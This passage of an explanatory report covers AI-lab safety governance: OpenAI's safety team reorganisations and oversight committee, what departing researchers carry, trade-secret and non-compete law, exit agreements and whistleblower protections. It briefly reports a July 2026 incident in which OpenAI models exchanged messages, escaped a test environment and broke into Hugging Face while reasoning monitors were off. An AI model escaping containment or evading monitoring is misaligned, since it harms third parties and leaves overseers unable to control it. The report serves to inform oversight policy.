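None of these teams could veto a model. Under the 2023 framework, Preparedness sent evidence to a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company, which made recommendations. The chief executive or a deputy decided, and the board could reverse the decision. The framework also let leaders act without the advisory group, which had no power to "filibuster". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, kept this basic process. Dissolving a team therefore removes a source of evidence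 and expected objections, but it doesn't remove any formal power to stop a release.

The formal power to hold back a release belongs to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI set up less than two weeks after Superalignment ended. OpenAI (2025) stated that the committee could delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns. The committee now belongs to the non-profit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a commitment that the committee could require safety measures, including halting a release.

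The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more data. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups critical of OpenAI, quotes this testimony but found no public sign that the committee had any staff of its own. The committee's part-time members depend on what OpenAI's employees discover and choose to pass on. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit, has since added Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. This gives the committee more expertise, but even an expert would struggle to assess a risk that nobody had tested for.

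### Microsoft and Meta in 2023

Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts. The team had about 30 members in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 had left about seven. Microsoft kept the separate office that writes its principles for responsible AI, but it lost some of the people who had helped product designers apply them. Former team members told reporters that designers often read the principles without knowing how to put them into practice.

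The team had also warned that Microsoft's new image generator could hurt artists by imitating their work, and suggested blocking prompts that named living artists. Employees said Microsoft launched a trial without adopting this proposal. Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response to the team's concerns.

When Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, it moved most of the members to the group building generative AI products and others to the group running AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. Layoffs had already shrunk the team, which reportedly had little independence and had to negotiate at length before other groups would adopt its ideas.

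Meta, like OpenAI, reassigned staff. A company that does this keeps their knowledge and can ask them about old decisions, while Microsoft could no longer count on that help. But reassigned staff get new managers and deadlines, and they can stop doing their old work without any public announcement.

### Should safety staff work separately?

Chen supports integration because he thinks safety staff should influence important decisions earlier. Zeff reports that Chen told employees OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Timing does matter, because a safety researcher who helps choose the training data can leave out dangerous material, while one who first sees the finished model two weeks before launch can only ask for a filter or a delay. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar argument when Superalignment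 ended, calling for "a very tight feedback loop" between safety work and the development of models.

A separate team can also give everyone else an excuse to ignore safety, and it doesn't guarantee resources. Superalignment, for example, was short of chips. Research meant for future systems often has immediate uses. Goldman notes that some of the most effective ways to control existing chatbots came from researchers who were mainly worried about AGI.

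The case against integration is that it discourages researchers from objecting. A researcher who reports to the person responsible for the next model depends on that person for promotion and computing power, and an objection may delay the launch on which that person is judged. Shorter release cycles, which Chen gave as a reason to integrate, increase this pressure. Making safety one of everyone's duties may also leave the company without anyone whose main duty is to object.

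Dividing the work by subject also makes it harder to notice dangers that come from combinations of abilities. The 2025 framework warns that a model skilled at cyberattacks and able to work alone for long periods could undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. The cybersecurity and self-improvement specialists might each notice only part of that problem.

OpenAI's most serious known incident, in July 2026, offers evidence for both sides. The company's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Not For Private Gain, one of OpenAI's teams had seen the models exchanging messages as early as May, but nobody understood the significance. On 27 June, staff who linked suspicious activity to the test advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI's tools for monitoring the models' reasoning did not run on these tests.

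The early warnings came before both the July merger and the disputed change to Preparedness, so neither could have caused staff to miss them. The incident happened even though OpenAI had a head of preparedness and a separate safety organisation at the time. But the failure was partly due to scattered information, which is an argument for having a group that sees all of it and can stop a test.

After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, official investigators recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority with its own funding and no responsibility for schedules or costs. The engineers who built and repaired the shuttle would stay in the programme, and only the power to approve exceptions to technical requirements would move elsewhere. AI companies could divide the work similarly. People who design safeguards have good reasons to work beside the people training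 the model, but those who judge whether the safeguards are sufficient should not report to anyone who needs a particular answer. They also need guaranteed computing power to run their own tests.

### Promises that outlast a team

A promise is more likely to survive a reorganisation if it binds the whole company and someone outside the company can act if the promise is broken. OpenAI has made several kinds of promises.

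| Form of promise | Example | Who can change it | Who can act on a breach | If the team dissolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge to a team | 20% of computing power for Superalignment | The company | Nobody outside; staff can complain or resign | Nobody is left to claim it |
| Company policy | Preparedness Framework | The company | Its leaders and board | The policy continues, and others take over the work |
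| Framework published under a law | Frontier Governance Framework | The company, within legal limits | A regulator, with fines | The company still has the duty |
| Agreement with a state | The board committee's power to halt releases | The company needs the state's agreement | The state's attorney general | The company still has the duty |

The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework promised a dedicated team and listed its tasks. The main text of the 2025 version instead assigns the central judgements to the Safety Advisory Group, so OpenAI could redistribute the Preparedness staff in 2026 without contradicting that text.

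The policy's strictest rule is also open to interpretation. OpenAI promised to halt development of any model with "critical" abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. According to Not For Private Gain, the company paused some work on Astra as the model's hacking abilities approached that level, restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and had classified the model as critical by September. OpenAI had announced new safeguards and promised to update the framework, but had not yet done so. It was up to OpenAI to judge whether these safeguards satisfied the rule.

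A legal duty removes some of that discretion, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and a European code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework mostly covers models that OpenAI releases to outsiders, says the company "may" seek outside input where the older policy provides for outside testing, and omits the promise to halt development at the critical level. OpenAI (2026) describes the older policy as the foundation of the new one and says the older policy includes practices beyond what the law requires. Failing to follow those extra practices would not by itself expose the company to a fine under SB 53.

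If OpenAI had made the 20% pledge legally binding, its lawyers would probably have insisted on defining the total, the unit of measurement and the yearly minimum, and they might have advised a much lower number. But a binding promise of 2% of the company's chip-hours each year, with a published account of who used them, would have given the 25 people who lost their team in May 2024 a specific commitment to cite.

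## What expertise departing researchers carry with them

The roughly 25 people whose team at OpenAI was disbanded in May 2024 kept what they had learned there, whether they moved to another team or another company. Researchers who leave an AI laboratory lose access to its code, data and chips, but they still remember how it trains its models, which ideas it tried and abandoned, and what a training run looks like when something is going wrong.

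### What leaves and what stays

The most valuable facts are often short. A researcher can easily remember the proportions of code and ordinary web pages in the training data, or the trick that stopped a large training run from collapsing, though nobody can memorise a model's billions of weights.

Researchers can take knowledge of failures with them just as easily. Suppose a laboratory tested ten ways to make training more efficient, at $1 million each, and only one worked. A rival that tried the same ten in random order would need 5.5 tests on average to find it. If the rival hires someone who remembers which one worked, it needs only one test and saves about $4.5 million. The old employer would struggle to notice, because the rival copied no files and only skipped some experiments.

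Judgement takes longer to acquire and is harder to describe. During a long training run the model's error sometimes jumps, and someone has to decide whether to wait or go back to an earlier checkpoint and lose days of work. Experienced researchers may make this decision well without being able to state a rule for it.

Researchers who leave lose access to what their colleagues know, and this loss is easy to underestimate. Probably nobody understands every part of a leading model, since one group may know how to filter the data and another how to keep thousands of chips working together. A researcher who leaves alone therefore takes only a small part of this knowledge, though a group of ten may take enough to start again.

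### Can a technology be forgotten?

If nobody writes a skill down, it can disappear when the last people who have it retire. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented" if designers stopped work and trained no successors. Later generations could build them again, but even with the old documents they would have to repeat much of the original work. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi compared such skill to riding a bicycle, which nobody teaches with a list of instructions.

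Some of their evidence came from interviews with American weapons designers. The designers simulated explosions on computers, but the programs only approximated reality, and designers needed experience to know which results to trust. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the study, a newcomer needed about five years to become useful. One interviewee put the number of good designers in the United States in the late 1980s at about fifty. Another had tried to write a secret textbook of everything the designers knew, but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

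Past attempts at copying support the designers' account. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it.

Britain's experience is closer to that of researchers who leave an AI laboratory. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb, and some later helped write a manual from memory. They could list the components clearly but often didn't know how to make them, because they hadn't worked on every part of the project. The British copy took five years, and its design differed from the original.

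MacKenzie concedes several weaknesses in the argument. The countries that copied the bomb also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. Some designers may have exaggerated the importance of judgement because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests. Unlike the first designers, anyone starting again would know that a bomb is possible, and they might settle for a crude one.

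The United States experienced uninvention on a small scale in the 2000s, when it needed more Fogbank, a secret material used in one of its warheads, long after closing the plant that made it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, reported that the government spent $69 million on production problems and that the first refurbished warhead was delayed by a year. The GAO blamed poor records and the departure of almost all the expert staff. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency responsible denied that it had lost the knowledge but acknowledged that retirements had made the work harder. Los Alamos later traced part of the trouble to an impurity in the original ingredients that the old process had depended on. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded its role.

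### How far this applies to AI

If every AI researcher retired tomorrow, people could still copy and run the open-weight models they had already downloaded.

Making a better model resembles designing a nuclear bomb in that large training runs, like nuclear tests, are too expensive to repeat often. Researchers instead predict the results from smaller experiments and learn from experience when those predictions are likely to fail. But latecomers have caught up much faster in AI than in nuclear weapons, where every later atomic bomb programme seems to have taken longer than the first. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept most of the method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model and an account of its own method. Knowing that the approach worked probably helped DeepSeek, which may also have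 learned from the answers of OpenAI's models.

Much of the craft of training is also in software that anyone can download. MacKenzie calls equipment that replaces a skill a "black box", and AI models are becoming one for research, since they now write much of the code and run many of the experiments. As a result, more of a laboratory's know-how ends up in logs and transcripts, which stay with the company. But a researcher who leaves can immediately rent a similar model, and so needs fewer colleagues.

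Iraq's nuclear programme suggests that buying technology can't fully make up for missing expertise. Iraq bought advanced equipment and weapons-related computer programs, but in 1991 it still had no finished design, partly because it lacked skilled people. AI models can do far more of the thinking than those tools could. But laboratories still compete fiercely for the people who direct research, which suggests that they don't yet expect models to replace those people's judgement.

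General knowledge of how to train a language model is now too widespread to disappear, but narrow knowledge is easier to lose. At Tarn, the invented laboratory, only five people knew the warning sign. If they took unrelated jobs, their discovery could be lost until someone else made it again.

### The effect on those who stay

It is hard to measure how much a departure harms the remaining researchers, because people often leave groups that are already in decline. Economists have avoided this problem by studying losses unrelated to how well the group was doing.

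In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) identified 112 eminent life scientists in the United States, from a pool of 10,349, who had died suddenly while still active in research. They studied 5,267 pairs of these scientists and their co-authors at US medical schools, comparing changes in the co-authors' output with changes in the output of similar scientists whose own eminent collaborators were still alive. After the death, the co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

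The fall was steeper for co-authors whose topics were close to those of the scientist who died. It was no steeper when that scientist had been well connected to the main funding agency, so the loss of useful contacts is an unlikely explanation. Missing technical skills can't explain all of it, because recent and frequent collaborators did only slightly worse than the others, and that difference may have been due to chance. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas.

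*Peer effects in science* (2012), by the economist Fabian Waldinger, found no evidence that scientists in Nazi Germany became less productive after losing colleagues in the same department. From 1933 the government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars, and universities lost roughly one in seven of their physicists and chemists and nearly one in five mathematicians. Some departments lost many people and others nobody. Waldinger used this difference to study the scientists who stayed, with records covering all German universities from 1925 to 1938.

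The departments still lost whatever the dismissed scientists would have produced. In a later study, Waldinger compared the dismissals with damage from Allied bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely departments differ), while losing 10% of its buildings lowered it by 0.05. The effect of losing scientists lasted for decades, but departments recovered from the damage to their buildings.

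Both economists' results suggest that when an AI researcher leaves, the people working on the same problem suffer most, wherever they are based. There seems to be no comparable study of AI laboratories, where the effect could be larger or smaller. Hundreds of people may depend on one component that the departing researcher understood best, but they share its code, and the person who wrote it is still alive and might answer questions. Unlike a death, a departure can also strengthen a competitor.

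### Where AI researchers go

Many departing researchers join another large laboratory. The investment firm SignalFire reported that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse (Fortune, 2025). Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%.

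By August 2026 OpenAI was gaining staff too. The data company Zeki found that OpenAI and Anthropic were doing well in the competition for engineers, while DeepMind and to some extent Meta were losing ground (Fortune, 2026). Those who left Google that summer included Noam Shazeer, who went to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper, who went to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

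Other researchers start companies. Former OpenAI employees, including several who had co-written its paper on the language model GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021. They had helped to discover how a model's performance improves with size, data and computing power, and could use that knowledge to plan new models. By December 2021 they had published research on a language model with 52 billion weights. Training it took money as well as expertise, and the company had raised $124 million that May.

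Later founders raised far more before they had a product. Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, raised $1 billion in September 2024, when it had about ten employees. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion in 2025 for Thinking Machines, which had recruited many of its staff from OpenAI. Investors were paying mainly for the founders' expertise, and the founders needed much of the money for chips because they could no longer use their former employers'.

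A start-up can easily lose its experts. In the summer of 2026 Lilian Weng, who had once led safety work at OpenAI, became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year. Axios cited a report that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI that helps build better AI.

### Hiring the staff and leaving the company

In 2024 three large technology companies each got a start-up's expertise without buying the company. Each hired the start-up's leaders and some of its staff, and paid for a licence to use its technology.

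| Start-up | Who hired its staff | Who moved | Reported payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | Two of the three founders and most of about 70 staff | About $650 million |
| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | The chief executive, other founders and most of the staff | About $330 million |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | Both founders and about 30 of roughly 130 staff | About $2.7 billion |

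The licence lets the new employer use what the staff remember without a dispute over trade secrets. Microsoft's payment reportedly included about $30 million for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the hiring. Such a deal can also avoid some of the scrutiny that a takeover attracts, though not always. In September 2024, Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team, together with the licence, counted as a merger that it could review, a rare case of a regulator treating a team and its know-how as a business. It then cleared the deal.

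All three start-ups survived at first and kept their own models, but had fewer people who understood them. Inflection began selling AI to businesses. Character.AI kept its app and most of its staff, but filed for bankruptcy 26 months after the deal. Losing its two founders may not have been decisive, but they had designed its earliest models and had been gone for over two years when the court and the states took an interest in the models. By then Shazeer had also left Google.

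### What a small group could afford

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability about sixfold each year. If the price of computing power stays the same, reaching the same ability as a $100 million training run today would cost about $17 million after one year, $3 million after two and less than $500,000 after three.

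Researchers who have left a laboratory benefit from these savings only if they keep learning, because the savings come from new methods. Someone who remembers only the old methods would still need $100 million, but could learn many of the new ones from papers, published code and new colleagues.

Secret methods also lose their value quickly. Suppose a laboratory's methods are six months ahead of anything public. At Ho's rate, they divide the computing power needed by the square root of six, or about 2.4. A researcher who left with those methods could help a new employer train the $100 million model for about $41 million. Six months later anyone could do the same, and the researcher would have no advantage unless they had invented something else.

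Ten people with $3 million therefore have little chance of overtaking the leading laboratories, which use the same improvements in much larger training runs. They have a better chance of reproducing an older model. If a laboratory cancels a $100 million model because it is too dangerous, former staff with $3 million might be able to train an equally capable one about two years later, or sooner by fine-tuning an open-weight model.

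This is a rough guide, because the sixfold figure is an average across many abilities and covers only computing power. The group would also have to pay for salaries, data and failed experiments. A dangerous skill that depends on scarce data, such as unpublished laboratory results, might not get cheaper nearly as fast.

### Paying weapons scientists to stay

Governments have tried to control the spread of expertise by employing the people who have it. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left behind an estimated 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists, many of whom lost much of their pay. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which began funding peaceful research in 1994. A sister centre opened in Ukraine.

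GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) describes how the centres worked. Scientists proposed projects, such as developing cancer drugs, and their own governments had to approve them. American officials then checked that the work could not help build weapons. They rejected a proposal for a rocket that would launch several satellites at once because it could also have launched several warheads. The centres paid senior scientists $20 to $22 a day, directly into their bank accounts, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day.

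In 2000 about 6,500 senior scientists, between 9% and 22% of the estimated total, worked on projects with American funding. Three-quarters of them spent four and a half months or less on this work, and auditors had no right under the agreements to check what they did for the rest of the year. Four biological weapons institutes under Russia's defence ministry never submitted a proposal.

The best evidence that Western grants helped comes from a survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reports that about a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria. The share was 12% among those with Western grants and 25% among those without, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball. Russian grants made no such difference, according to the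 abstract of Ball and Gerber's paper.

That gap may exaggerate the effect of the grants, because scientists who sought and won Western money may already have been less willing to work for those countries. The ISTC programme itself paid for the survey, which measured what people said they would consider. The survey also left out the institutes of the atomic energy ministry, which refused access.

In 1996 a US National Academies committee judged the ISTC successful and modest in cost. But auditors told Congress in 2001 that it was hard to prove that programmes of this kind prevented the spread of expertise (GAO's *Programs Designed to Reduce the Threat Posed by Weapons of Mass Destruction* summarises the testimony). A similar programme run by the US Energy Department drifted from its purpose. More than half of a sample of about 6,450 scientists it had supported claimed no weapons experience,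 according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), and some institutes were using the money to recruit young scientists. Russia withdrew from the ISTC in 2015, and the centre moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan, where it continues to fund research.

A payment scheme makes more sense for people whose employer has just collapsed than for leading AI researchers whom companies want to hire. No government could keep those researchers for $22 a day or outbid the companies. At Tarn, at most eight people knew the two unpublished findings. Paying each of them $50,000 for six months' work would cost up to $400,000, and they could use that time to sort the archive and write down the evidence for the warning sign. The scheme would need to begin before they found other jobs, and the official winding up the company would have to restore their access to the files.

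## What a departing researcher still owes, and may disclose

Departing researchers remember a laboratory's methods, so the laboratory relies on rules about what they may do with that knowledge. Some rules come from a contract the researchers signed when they joined, and others from papers the company presents on their last day. Trade secret law applies even if they signed nothing.

| Duty | How long it lasts | Who can enforce it | After the employer closes |
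|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | As the contract provides, often for as long as the information stays secret | The employer | A buyer or the bankruptcy estate can take over the right to sue |
| Trade secret law | As long as the information is valuable and the owner protects it | The owner; prosecutors in criminal cases | Ownership passes with the secret, but protection ends if nobody guards it |
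| Non-compete term | Often 6 to 12 months in Britain; void in California | The employer | Hard to enforce without a business to protect |
| Non-disparagement clause | Often no end date | The employer | May survive on paper, but few people would have a reason to sue |
| Equity that the company can withdraw | Until the company gives up the right or the holder sells | The employer, without going to court | Usually worthless if the company is insolvent |

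### Confidentiality agreements

A typical confidentiality agreement covers everything an employee learns at work that isn't public, from training methods to test results and business plans. It doesn't cover general skill, which courts treat as the employee's own. A researcher who moves to a rival may use their judgement about when to restart a failing training run, but not the exact mix of data their old employer trained on. Much of what researchers know is harder to classify, and lawyers argue about whether knowing which experiments failed, for example, is a secret or just experience.

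An employer that discovers a breach can ask a court for damages or an order to stop it. But breaches are hard to discover, because a conversation between old colleagues leaves no record.

If the employer goes bankrupt, a trustee can sell its right to sue. If nobody takes over that right, the duty gradually becomes harder to enforce. A Delaware corporation normally continues to exist for three years after it dissolves, so that it can sue and settle its affairs. Suppose Tarn, the invented laboratory, dissolved without transferring its rights. After three years, its 40 former employees would still have promised to keep its secrets, but hardly anyone could enforce that promise, even though Tarn's method for stripping safeguards from open-weight models might still work.

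### The Ding case

Trade secret protection can last for decades, but a single leak can end it. In the United States, an owner can sue under state law or the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, normally within three years of discovering the theft. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, which matters after a closure because the government can afford a case that the former owner can't. Prosecutors still have to prove that the owner took reasonable steps to protect the secret.

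In the best-known criminal case about AI, *United States v. Linwei Ding*, a Google software engineer uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Ding was also negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and later founded his own company. Prosecutors identified 105 of the documents as trade secrets about the chips and supercomputers Google uses to train large models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.

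According to the indictment, Google noticed some uploads in December 2023 and accepted Ding's signed statement that he had deleted the files. He downloaded the stolen material to his own computer later that month, less than two weeks before he resigned.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft*). In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions, which required proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but not the theft convictions (The Standard, *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). Chhabria noted that nothing at the trial had indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government (MLex, *Former Google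 engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

Each of those seven counts carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports an additional fine of $2,500, while Business Today (2026) reports $25,000. Ding was appealing in October, when the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions cover five Chinese entities, his company and four connected to the investment firm MiraclePlus, and bar Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds.

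The theft was relatively easy to prove because Ding copied files and the uploads left dated records. If he had left with only a few of the same facts in his memory, prosecutors might have had no evidence to show the jury.

### Suing the new employer

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files in July, shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. A month later, xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to get xAI's secrets.

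Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI on 15 June 2026. She ruled that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to misappropriate trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). xAI had already rewritten its complaint once, and Lin did not let it do so again. xAI had still not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

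The ruling left open whether Li took anything, but it suggests that a laboratory can hire a competitor's engineers with little legal risk if it neither asks for their old employer's secrets nor knowingly uses them. This protects researchers' freedom to change jobs, but a company whose methods reached a rival through hiring will struggle to prove it, because the rival holds the evidence.

### Non-compete terms

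A non-compete term avoids this problem of proof by barring the researcher from working for rivals. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, has refused to enforce such terms against employees since 1872. Since 2024 state law has treated them as void wherever the employee signed them. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationally, but a court struck down its rule in 2024 and the agency abandoned its appeal a year later. The Defend Trade Secrets Act stops a federal court from blocking someone's new job merely because of what they know.

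British courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonably necessary. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some of its British staff to non-competes of up to a year, on full pay. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls sixfold each year, so after a year other developers would need only a sixth as much to match the abilities a departing researcher had been working on. A year-long clause also keeps safety researchers idle, including those whose methods the old employer would be happy to share.

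A closure can free British employees from restrictions on their later work. Under *General Billposting v Atkinson*, a 1909 House of Lords decision, an employer that wrongfully dismisses someone generally can't enforce such restrictions. A failing laboratory that dismisses its staff without notice or pay in lieu may therefore free them to join a competitor immediately, though they would still have to respect its trade secrets.

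### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a release that contained a permanent non-disparagement clause and forbade them to reveal that the clause existed. If they refused, OpenAI's documents allowed it to cancel equity they had already earned. The journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the arrangement in Vox.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later counted departures from OpenAI's safety staff, had refused to sign. He told *The New York Times* that he expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and had his signature. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement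 clause, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them.

Equity is a powerful way to enforce silence because the company doesn't have to go to court. It can cancel a former employee's units and leave them to sue. It can also let them keep the units but exclude them from the occasional sales that a private company arranges for shareholders, which are often their only chance to sell. After further criticism, OpenAI said in June 2024 that former employees could take part in these sales on the same terms as current ones.

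Anthropic, like OpenAI, used non-disparagement clauses. In July 2024 it acknowledged that some of its severance agreements contained them, and said it was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. Both companies changed course after publicity, without a court ruling. A buyer that took over their contracts might not feel bound by these changes unless the company had confirmed them in writing to each person.

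That July, whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements had required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. An SEC rule forbids anyone from hindering reports of possible securities violations to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make disclosures.

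### Who the whistleblower laws protect

The SEC rule helps only if the problem involves a possible violation of securities law, such as misleading investors. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also lets anyone, including a former employee or contractor, reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The owner can't win a trade secret case against them for doing so. But a model can be dangerous without violating any law, and lawmakers have written newer rules partly to fill that gap.

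| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | A bill in Congress | Applies to breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026 |
| Current employees | Only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Former employees | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes, for what they learned through the job |
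| Contractors | No | Yes | Yes, including subcontractors' staff |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's rules for developers | Violations of federal law involving AI, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and some security flaws | Breaches of EU law |
| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a covered safety role with power to investigate or fix the problem | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or someone with authority inside the company | The company or the responsible authority; the public in limited cases |

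SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These incidents include a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe such a danger exists.

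The law forbids these companies to retaliate against a covered employee for a protected report, or to enforce a contract that prevents such a report. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and tell company directors about reports at least once a quarter.

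An engineer who loses their job after reporting a danger can sue under SB 53's whistleblower provisions. It is much less clear whether an engineer who resigns before reporting is protected, because the statute covers a "covered employee" and doesn't mention former employees. They could argue that the ban on contracts that prevent a disclosure still applies to the agreement they signed while employed, but this is uncertain. Contract evaluators have no protection under these provisions. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected violations of law, but not those who report a danger that breaks no rule.

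Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover current and former workers, and no contract could waive the rights it gives them. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if the department took too long to decide, sue in federal court for reinstatement and double back pay. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, though a senator could reintroduce it.

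The EU directive protects the widest range of people and is the only one of the three that protects some disclosures to the public. A worker may go public after reporting to an authority that took no appropriate action within three months, or six in some justified cases. They may go public immediately if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that an authority would probably not deal with the breach. Employers can't remove these rights by contract. But the directive covers only breaches of EU law, and a researcher employed in San Francisco would find it hard to rely on because it works through member states' national laws.

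All three depend to some extent on the employer still operating. After a closure, nobody reads the anonymous channel and there is no manager to tell. The attorney general's office is still there, but a person who had already won a retaliation claim might have to seek payment alongside the company's other creditors.

### The October 2026 firings

In early October 2026 OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager who had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe.

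OpenAI says a "thorough investigation" found that all three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not publicly identified the information or the policies.

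Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied being the source of a September article in The Information about a possible loss of *monitorability* in OpenAI's Astra model. Monitorability is the ability to follow a model's written reasoning and notice when it is planning something harmful. They argued that they had no motive to leak, because the article damaged their efforts to get laboratories to agree on limits.

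Each also gave a separate account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the investigation, and he tried to follow them as they stood.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, kept his managers informed and believed that senior leaders supported the work. He wrote on X that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

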